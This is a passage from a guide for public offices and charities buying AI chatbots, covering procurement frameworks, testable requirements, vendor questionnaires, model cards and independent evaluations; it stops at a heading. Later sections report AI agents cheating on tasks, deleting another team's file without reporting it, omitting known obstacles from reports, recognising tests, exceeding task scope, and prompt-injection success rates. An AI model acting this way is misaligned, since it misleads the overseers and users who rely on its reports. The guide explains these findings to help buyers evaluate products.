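The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI commit the supplier to measures such as managing risks, documenting the system and reaching agreed levels of accuracy. The March 2025 version has a full form for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter form for others. Details go in annexes, so the clauses suit a buyer that already knows what accuracy it needs. A buyer that doesn't would have a contract that leaves the safety standard unspecified.

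Since 2024, California has asked bidders to disclose any generative AI in their offers and describe it on a standard form. The department making the purchase also assesses the risk of the planned use. The form helps buyers notice AI they might otherwise miss, but a description of a system is weak evidence of how often it errs.

IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, covers the whole process of buying AI: defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product separately, negotiating the contract and monitoring the result. Evaluating them separately is useful because a reliable company can sell a poor chatbot. A small office may find the full process burdensome, and the buyer still has to decide what requirements a product must meet.

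### Guidance for charities and aid organisations

The most complete guidance for aid organisations is SAFE AI, a free framework funded by the British government. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, built it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The May version, *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), sorts each use of AI into one of three risk tiers. Version 1.2 replaced it in August, and CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page describes the same tiers.

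Tier 1 covers internal, advisory uses, such as summarising notes, where staff can easily reverse mistakes. The process is expected to take a day or two. Tier 2 covers AI that influences operational decisions while people keep control, and takes one to two weeks. Tier 3 covers anything that directly affects people's access to assistance, protection or information, and its timetable varies.

A pantry-finder that the public uses would fall into Tier 3 even at a charity with four staff, because the tiers depend on the risk to people, not the organisation's size. That is right in principle, but it means a very small charity would be expected to involve the community in the design, monitor the system continuously and probably hire independent specialists.

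At a decision gate, the project must pause until the organisation approves the next step, and the people who build or configure the system can't also approve its launch. Before design starts, the organisation checks whether the problem is real and whether AI suits it. Before development, it reviews the design, risks and safeguards. Before launch, it compares test results with what it approved earlier, and it continues to hold reviews while the system is in use. McElhinney and colleagues treat a decision to stop the project as a proper outcome. Their reasons for refusing AI include having no way for people to challenge an error, and adopting it mainly because of cost pressure or a donor's expectations.

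Procurement comes after the first two gates, so a charity should know what it needs before it negotiates with a vendor. The procurement step has it specify accuracy, languages, data protection and notice of model changes. The step also lists eight minimum contract terms, including liability for AI errors that harm people, a right to audit the system and a right to leave with the data in a usable format. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* page notes that standard procurement doesn't yet include audit, change-notice and exit rights.

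If a supplier refuses to include the minimum terms, the charity should treat this as a red line. This rule is the closest the public and charity guidance comes to a pass mark, and a non-expert can apply it. But a food bank paying a monthly subscription to a large software company will almost certainly not get audit rights. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that dominant suppliers may refuse to give aid organisations the information they need, and suggest that the organisations press suppliers together. Until this works, a small charity that follows the rule strictly would have to give up many mainstream products. It could reasonably keep the red line for Tier 3 uses and accept standard terms for summarising notes.

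The framework also refers readers to a separate SAFE AI Procurement Guide with questions for suppliers. The companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), mentions the guide several times but has no chapter with that title. The procurement step in the main framework is therefore the better place to start.

NetHope, a consortium of aid organisations, offers a toolkit for judging whether AI suits a problem, and NTEN offers templates for a nonprofit's own AI policy. A charity choosing between two vendors, however, would get more from the Australian questions.

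### How the guidance compares

| Guidance | Force and coverage | What buyers ask for | Safety threshold | Can the answers separate two vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, M-25-21 | Binding on most federal agencies | Evidence for testing and an impact assessment, if high-impact | None | Only through the agency's own tests |
| OMB, M-25-22 | Binding on most federal agencies; exempts common software | Access for testing, data terms, documentation | Agency sets it | Yes, if every bidder takes the same test |
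| OMB, M-26-04 | Binding on federal agencies that buy language models | Four documents, plus optional disclosures | None | Barely, without the optional disclosures |
| *PPN 017* | Advisory; UK central government | Whether the supplier uses AI | None | No |
| *Questions to ask AI suppliers* | Advisory; Australian organisations | Limits, accountability, complaints | None | Roughly |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary; public buyers | Commitments on risk, documentation and accuracy | Parties set it | Little; they mainly bind the winner |
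| California's form | Required in state purchases | A description of any generative AI | None | By description only |
| IEEE 3119 | Voluntary; any buyer | Separate evidence on vendor and product | Buyer sets it | Yes, if the buyer designs the scoring |
| SAFE AI, by McElhinney and colleagues | Voluntary; aid organisations | Performance needs and eight contract terms | Buyer sets it | By whether they accept the terms |

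Leaving thresholds to the buyer is defensible, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for finding food pantries could be disastrous in medical triage. But the guidance rarely shows non-experts how to set a threshold.

### Turning "the chatbot must be safe" into requirements

"The chatbot must be safe" does no work in a tender, because every vendor will agree to it. A testable requirement describes a situation, something that a person can count or check, a limit, and the evidence that will settle the matter. The benefits office could begin by asking its caseworkers how bad advice has hurt residents before. It might arrive at these five, with illustrative numbers:

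| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| 1. Given 300 realistic questions from people who qualify for a benefit, the chatbot tells no more than three of them that they don't. | The office's own test. Caseworkers write the questions, keep them from the vendors and mark the answers against current rules. |
| 2. Across those questions and another 100 from people who don't qualify, it answers at least 80% correctly. Whenever it declines to answer, it gives a caseworker's phone number. | Transcripts from the same test, with a count of correct, wrong and declined answers. |
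| 3. When someone asks the same question in standard English, in misspelled English and in Spanish, the answer about eligibility stays the same in at least 98 of 100 cases. | Caseworkers rewrite 100 of the questions, and a bilingual colleague checks the Spanish answers. |
| 4. No company keeps a resident's conversation for more than 30 days or trains a model on it. | The vendor's list of every company that receives the text, each company's written terms, and the settings on the county's account. |
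| 5. No new model version or change to the standing instructions goes live until the office has repeated its test. | A demonstration that the vendor can delay an update and restore the previous version, plus its record of changes for an existing customer. |

The first two requirements have to go together because a chatbot could meet the first by declining every question, which would make it useless. A chatbot that told everybody they qualified would also meet the first, but it would fail the second because it would be right on only 300 of the 400 questions, or 75%. The 80% limit is close to the roughly 79% of questions GOV.UK Chat would answer correctly if its 90% accuracy applied to the 88% it answers.

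The office can set its limit on wrong refusals by looking at the service it already runs. OMB's impact assessments compare the expected benefit of AI with existing agency processes, and a county can do the same by giving some of the questions to its own staff. If caseworkers wrongly turn away 2% of eligible people, a limit of 1% is demanding but defensible. A limit of zero could exclude a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

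The number of questions matters as much as the limit on mistakes. If the office asks 300 questions and allows three mistakes, a chatbot that wrongly turns away 3% of eligible people has only about a 2% chance of passing, while one that wrongly turns away 0.5% has about a 93% chance. If the office asked only 30 questions and allowed no mistakes, the 3% chatbot would pass about 40% of the time.

Requirement 3 covers both bias and language. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a model's performance in less widely used languages can fall in ways that suppliers' benchmarks don't show. They list dropped negations among the mistakes to look for, and in benefits advice a missing "not" reverses the answer. An office whose residents speak Somali or Haitian Creole should test those languages as well as Spanish, which is relatively well supported.

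Requirement 4 relies on documents and account settings because test questions can't show that a company deletes conversations. M-25-22 similarly requires federal contracts to permanently ban vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. Requirement 5 adapts another idea from that memo, in which OMB encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before they release a new version, or go back to the old one if the new one fails. A small vendor may be unable to keep an old version forever, because developers retire their models, but it can promise enough notice for the office to repeat the test.

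These requirements don't cover jailbreaks. If the vendor later connects the chatbot to case files, the office will need a sixth requirement that no one can use it to see another resident's records.

The procurement officer doesn't have to write all this alone. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a guide for public buyers, treats buying AI as a team effort and warns procurement officials that they are unlikely to have all the answers. For this chatbot, caseworkers can supply the questions and correct answers, and privacy or legal staff can read the data terms. A manager has to choose the limits, because someone must take responsibility for how many residents the chatbot will wrongly turn away.

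## Reading vendor questionnaires and model cards

Before the benefits office tests anything, it will have documents to read. The vendor may fill in a questionnaire about the product, and the developer usually publishes a model card about the model inside it. Questionnaires tend to contain very few test results. Model cards contain a lot, but many are about things a benefits chatbot will never do.

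### What vendors disclose on the FactSheet

The AI FactSheet is one of the most widely used questionnaires in American local government. The GovAI Coalition, which state and local governments started in 2023, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions, which cover a system's purpose, training data and performance, and how the vendor governs it. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use the form. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, and vendors generally have to submit one before they can join. Its reviewers mostly check that a form is complete, so each government has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

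In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. Two researchers with AI expertise independently rated each answer from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific, substantive information), then settled their disagreements.

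Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top mark for intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest mark for training data and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its datasets were "collected with proprietary methods".

The forms were worse on performance. In 21 of them (22 elsewhere in the paper), the vendor reported no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't run the same test on a rival product.

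CDT's wording for performance answers is simple enough for a non-expert to apply to any bid:

| Mark | What the vendor discloses about testing | Example from the FactSheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or reassurance without specifics | "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without the method | Precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
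| 3 | Method and results, who ran the tests, and when the vendor repeats them | None of the 39 |

The vendor that reported 79.5% also defined precision as giving a correct answer that addresses what the question specifically asked. It didn't describe the test questions, but its definition and its admission that it missed its own target are more useful to a buyer than a claim of "high accuracy".

Several vendors answered the performance question with business figures, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Staff time matters to a benefits office, but these figures don't measure accuracy. A chatbot that confidently gives residents wrong answers would also reduce phone calls, at least until residents started filing appeals.

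Reviewers can spot some gaps without expertise. On the form's question about responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the answer blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still "in progress".

Vendors in general would probably score lower than these did, because vendors that join a coalition promoting disclosure are likely to be more open than average. But CDT didn't design its rubric for this form, so the researchers had to decide which questions matched which part of the rubric, and other reviewers might have scored some forms differently.

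### Why the answers are thin

Vendors expect anything they write on the form to become public. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and public-records laws can force a government to release other documents. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed" (a reference to the Freedom of Information Act) and could end up in a competitor's hands. Another called its methods "our edge" and said it wouldn't put them on the form.

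Concern about copying is a good reason for a vendor to withhold the exact instructions it gives its model, but a weaker reason to withhold an error rate, which nobody could use to copy the product. However, a rival could quote the error rate in a sales pitch, so a vendor that publishes an accurate one takes a risk that competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

The registry also works as a marketplace, so vendors write for it to attract customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition had asked for evidence that a system was safe and suited a government's needs, but the document was also a vendor's first chance to impress a customer. Some agency staff wanted a sales document too. A finance specialist said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

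Many vendors also can't answer some of the questions, because a developer may not tell a small firm what text a model was trained on. Some vendors suggested that the form offer standard entries for the most common models to save time. But vendors do know which model they rent, what instructions they have added and how the finished product performed in their tests. A vendor can therefore reasonably say that the developer doesn't disclose its training data, but it should be able to report how often its chatbot is wrong.

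Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet is still useful, mainly for opening a conversation, because even a vague answer gives the agency something to ask about. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". The benefits office could describe its use case and ask about results there. Another vendor said it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", so an agency could ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency and knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

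They therefore advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and advise governments to add audits, pilots or tests of their own. This is sensible, but the study's evidence that the forms are vague is much stronger than its evidence that conversations with vendors clarify them. Interviewees described conversations that went well, but nobody measured how much agencies learned from them. Conversations also depend on the buyer knowing which answers to pursue. In a competitive tender, the office should put its follow-up questions to every bidder, so that no vendor gains an advantage from having friendlier sales staff.

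### What a security certificate covers

According to Kuehnert and colleagues, agencies that can't judge a vendor's answers often use SOC 2 reports and ISO certification as rough signs of sound practice. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's account of how a company protects its customers' data. ISO 27001, the best-known ISO security standard, covers how a company manages information security.

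These documents are evidence about data handling because someone outside the company has looked at practices such as who can open customer records and how the company removes access when an employee leaves. They are relevant to the office's requirement about residents' conversations, but the office would still need to see the retention period and the terms on training.

These certifications are not evidence about the chatbot's answers. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certification exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular setting. ISO 42001, a newer standard for AI, also covers how an organisation manages its AI work and doesn't set an error rate for any product.

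The office should check which company a certificate covers. A small vendor may attach one that belongs to its cloud host or to the model's developer, which wouldn't cover the vendor's own staff and servers. The auditor's report states which company, services and dates it covers, so a non-expert can check this in a few minutes.

### What a developer's card contains

Federal tenders for language models must request a model card, a system card or something similar, and other buyers can download one. The idea comes from machine-learning research. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and similar proposals argued that a structured document would reveal a developer's design choices and describe a model's behaviour, limits and proper uses. IBM researchers proposed a "factsheet" for AI services in 2019, and the GovAI form takes its name and part of its approach from such work.

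Cards have since become very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, health advice, false statements, deception and catastrophic misuse, among other subjects. Its contents page is a good guide to what the developer worries about. The section on hallucinations (false statements the model presents as fact) takes up about a page, as does the one on data and training. The section on monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions, takes up nearly 30.

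This balance may be reasonable for a company developing very powerful AI, but it's wrong for a benefits office. Staff there would do better to search for "hallucination", "refusal", "prompt injection" and "safeguards" than to start on page one.

Developers' summaries can help a customer decide whether to upgrade to a new model. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" and that its mental-health results were similar to its predecessor's. In a short numbered overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones. Because each company compares its new model with its own older one, these summaries don't help a customer choose between the two companies.

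Google divides the material differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's model cards as a source of "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company put its assessment of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, in a separate report. A buyer who reads only the card might wrongly conclude that Google hadn't assessed those risks.

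#### Who writes it

The developer of a model writes its model card, runs most of the tests and decides what to include. Some outside bodies also contribute. For example, the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Outside testers often have little time, and the model may change while they test it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological misuse that began on 26 October and ended on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A statement that outside experts tested a model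 is therefore incomplete unless the buyer knows which version they tested and with which safeguards.

Developers do publish unflattering results about their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

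Given a finding like this, a benefits office whose chatbot ever submits forms for residents should confirm with the receiving system that each form arrived, rather than rely on the chatbot's report. The office can also ask the vendor whether the change to refusals has made the chatbot decline more ordinary questions.

#### What a buyer can't learn from it

A model card covers the model in the configurations the developer tested, and the vendor's product may be set up differently. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the API, the connection other firms pay to use, without those instructions. The small firm selling the benefits chatbot uses the API and writes its own instructions. If they contain no safety guidance, Anthropic's website results will overstate how well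 the chatbot handles harmful requests.

A model's name may not be enough to determine which safeguards it has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

Model cards barely cover some subjects. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, even though the system card is long. A food bank may care which languages the training data covered, though it doesn't need to know a model's architecture.

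Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of test transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A pseudonymous critic, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the card makes the model look better than it is, or by how much. An office that writes its own test should make the questions look like ones residents send.

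### One hazard in several cards

Developers are hard to compare on even one hazard, as the published figures for prompt injection show. Prompt injection means giving an AI system instructions meant to override the ones it should follow. In a direct attack, the user types these instructions. In an indirect attack, someone hides them in material the system reads, such as an email or an uploaded file. A chatbot that reads only the county's own benefit rules has little exposure to indirect attacks, but one that reads residents' uploaded letters has much more.

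TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's results from August 2026. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October, and Cross (2026) reports its figures in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. VentureBeat describes a 212-page card that Anthropic released in February.

| Model | Attack | What the figure counts | Result |
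|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, generated by OpenAI's automated attacker | Share of attacks that succeed | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Average share of attacks that succeed | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | Share of attacks that the model resists | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | Share of attacks that the model resists | 97.13% |
| Anthropic's model of February 2026, safeguards off | Prompt injection against an agent | Attacks that succeed on a single attempt | 17.8% |
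| The same, safeguards off | The same | Attacks that succeed by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| The same, safeguards on | The same | Attacks that succeed by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |

The reported attack success rates, 57.1% for Anthropic's model and 3.77% for OpenAI's, can't show which model is safer. Anthropic's figure is for attackers given up to 200 tries, while OpenAI's is an average over single attacks. Anthropic's single-attempt figure is still higher, at 17.8%, but the company measured it without safeguards, and the two developers used different attacks in different settings. The models also came out about six months apart.

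OpenAI reports successful attacks in one set of figures and failed attacks in the other, which makes the two awkward to compare. If GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of indirect attacks, 2.87% succeed. That is an improvement on the 3.77% success rate in the other set, provided that OpenAI ran the same test both times. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages describe attacks in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

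The Anthropic figures are the most alarming in the table and also the most informative. They show that attackers succeed more often when they keep trying, and that the safeguards helped but still let through more than half of persistent attacks. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not break down its results by the type of agent under attack. As with vendors' accuracy figures, a buyer who picks the best-looking number may penalise the developer that tested hardest.

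Anthropic reports in its summary for the newer Opus 5.5 that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so customers who have those safeguards may see better results. Before using a number from Google or any other vendor, the buyer needs to know the kind of attack, what the percentage counts, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the safeguards were on.

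### Missing, late and corrected cards

Vendors sometimes release a model before publishing its card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publishing this kind of information. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later. Google has since expanded its cards, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier ones did.

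The benefits office could add to its update requirement that the vendor may not switch to a new model until its model card is published and someone at the vendor has read it.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026. According to the change log, on 22 September OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. OpenAI was right to publish the correction, but a buyer who had already copied the old scores into a comparison might not have known about it. The office should save a dated copy of each card and check for corrections before deciding.

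The tests change too. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the jailbreak questions that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. Removing them makes sense because they can't help distinguish between models, but the remaining questions are harder, so the same model would score lower than on the full set. One of the GPT-5.2 models also did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and considered the rest a real decline in some cases.

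*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores the companies that train large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they were weaker on explaining their methods, involving outsiders and giving enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. They also seldom dealt properly with overlap between training data and test questions, which lets a model score well by reproducing memorized answers.

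The average depends on which companies and questions each edition includes, so the fall doesn't mean every company disclosed less. The 2025 edition also came out before the 2026 cards. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored above average, as did those that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A buyer can use the index to see which developers disclose more. It doesn't measure whether their models are safe, so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting an unsafe model.

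### Working through a vague answer

One vendor in the FactSheet study described its product's performance as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose that a firm bidding to supply the benefits chatbot gives the same answer and attaches the developer's model card. A member of staff with no technical training could work through the papers like this:

1. Write down the exact product, model and version that each document covers, with its date. If the vendor names only a family of models, such as GPT or Claude, the office can't tell which card applies.
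2. Go through the office's own requirements and note which document has evidence on each. The 90% might bear on how many questions the chatbot answers correctly. It is no help on wrongly turning people away, on Spanish, on how long anyone keeps conversations, or on updates.
3. Search the card for the harms that matter to the office, and skip most of the rest.
4. Beside each useful figure, record what the tester asked, what counted as a success, how many attempts there were, who did the marking and which safeguards were on. Leave a blank where the document doesn't give the answer.
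5. Turn the blanks into questions and send them to the vendor in writing, with equivalent questions to every other bidder.

Nearly all the details behind the 90% figure are missing. Answers to these questions would supply most of them. The answers on the right are invented, but a firm that had done the testing could write similar ones in an afternoon.

| Question to the vendor | Why the office needs to know | An answer it could use |
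|---|---|---|
| Which questions did you test, and where did they come from? | Easy questions produce high scores. | "250 questions from another county's call records, without names." |
| What counted as accurate? | An answer can be true and still leave out a deadline. | A written rule, with three marked examples, including a borderline one. |
| What happened in the other 10%? | Declining to answer does less harm than a confident mistake. | "It declined 16 and got nine wrong. In four of the nine, it told an eligible person that they didn't qualify." |
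| Who marked the answers? | Sales staff may be generous, and automated graders make mistakes. | "Two of that county's caseworkers marked all 250." |
| Which model version, instructions and filters did you use, and when? | The firm may have tested something different from what it is selling. | A version name and a date, with a list of everything that has changed since. |
| May we see the questions and answers? | The office's caseworkers can spot errors that the vendor's markers missed. | A spreadsheet, or a screen-sharing session if the firm is worried about publication. |

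The answer about the other 10% is the most valuable. The invented vendor's chatbot wrongly turned away four people in 250 questions, or 1.6%. Its error rate among eligible people is higher, because some of those questions would have come from people who didn't qualify. The office's limit was three in 300 eligible people, or 1%. A product with "90% accuracy" could easily exceed that limit, and nobody could have known this from the original answer.

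One vendor might reply with a lower figure, perhaps 84%, because it has repeated the test with harder questions and a stricter rule. The office should trust that figure more than the original 90%, and should tell its scoring panel why. Another vendor might refuse to share its questions because they came from a customer. That is reasonable, but the vendor could still describe the questions and answer everything else in the table.

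If a vendor can't find anyone who knows how the 90% was calculated, the office should write "no evidence" in its comparison and leave the number out. Otherwise a colleague who opens the file later will see 90% next to a competitor's documented 84% and assume the first chatbot is better.

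## Using independent tests and safety ratings

Bidders' own accuracy figures are hard to compare because each bidder picks its own questions. Outside testers avoid this problem by testing several companies on the same questions or judging them against the same standards, and buyers can usually read the results for free. But outside testers mostly assess the developer's model or the developer as a company, and a model's rating can distinguish two bidders only if they use different models.

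### Tests of how models behave

The newest large comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, test new models as they come out, and publish the results. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models, but not every model has results for every benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, for example, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

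Most press coverage has been about the benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent finds a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

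The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
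| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so even its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

The differences between one company's models are as striking as those between companies. A vendor that says only that it uses "Gemini" could mean a model that cheats in 8% of runs or one that cheats in 63%. Google uses the Flash name for its faster, cheaper models, which a small vendor may well choose to save money. The office therefore needs the exact model name before it can look anything up.

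A chatbot that only answers questions has few chances to cheat like this. The benchmark would matter much more to an office buying an agent to clear a backlog of applications, because the agent might simply close the difficult ones. Gray Swan's test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is more relevant to the benefits chatbot. A resident who writes "I suppose I earn too much to claim" may need the chatbot to disagree. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test.

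MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs AILuminate, which grades how chat systems respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons says one aim is to inform purchasers. The safety test covers 12 hazard categories and has over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private. MLCommons sends each prompt to the system and uses a group of specialised AI models to judge whether the response breaks its written standard.

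The grades are words that a non-expert can read at a glance, but most of them are relative:

| Grade | How many responses break the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference comes from two open-weight models. Suppose the reference gave a bad response to 2% of prompts. A buyer could then see the same "Good" grade for a system that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 3%. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which works out to fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 private prompts.

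AILuminate probably can't distinguish between the leading models in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several of them received "Good" or "Very Good", and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. A buyer could still use the grade as a minimum standard and be wary of a chatbot built on a model rated "Fair" or "Poor".

The safety test also leaves out much of what worries a benefits office. Each test is a single question and response, so it can't catch a chatbot that goes wrong in the fifth message of a conversation. MLCommons excludes bias for the same reason. The grade covers harmful content, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot gets benefit rules right. A standard for agents is still in development, according to *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons.

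### Government evaluators

Governments test advanced models mainly to learn how the models could affect national security. The results are public and come from people who don't sell AI, but seldom cover what a buyer needs to know.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

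The score of 12 out of 12 measures the model's ability as an attacker, not its safety. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model that way. The result should worry a county's IT security staff, who may face attackers with similar tools, but it has little bearing on whether to buy a benefits chatbot that runs on GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's work on cheating is more relevant to buyers. In July 2026, AISI published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if, without being prompted to cheat, the model went outside the task's scope or did something explicitly prohibited. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

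Every model cheated at least once. The Chinese news account *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report", by 茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. One model kept trying to complete a task that AISI had set up wrongly and that no model could complete. It eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

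The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when researchers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. This is another reason for an office to check an agent's work in its own records.

The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's focus areas, listed in a March presentation (NIST, 2026), include supporting the adoption and secure deployment of American AI, protecting it from adversaries, and tracking competition with China. None of these involves rating products for local governments, but an agency considering a Chinese model would have good reason to look for CAISI's findings.

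NIST has also searched old test transcripts for agents that cheated on benchmarks, for example by finding information about the answer that they weren't supposed to have. It warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The benchmarks covered different sets of models, so a buyer can't use the counts to rank them.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, tests performance, according to NIST's own documents, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described it as focused on "AI model safety analysis". Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data that is new to them. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. The video results might eventually help a police department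 that is buying video analysis, but AITE doesn't yet cover anything useful to a benefits office.

AITE could become more useful because outsiders can supply the tests. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, a "data provider" submits a private dataset and a task, and receives careful measurements of how top models perform on it. Counties could pool questions written by their caseworkers and submit them. NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty.

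A shared test would take a while to set up. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and in its early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can add them. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do similarly well on new tasks, and it doesn't endorse products. Even so, a shared test would probably help small counties more than separate tests that each county struggles to write.

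### Ratings of companies and ratings for particular users

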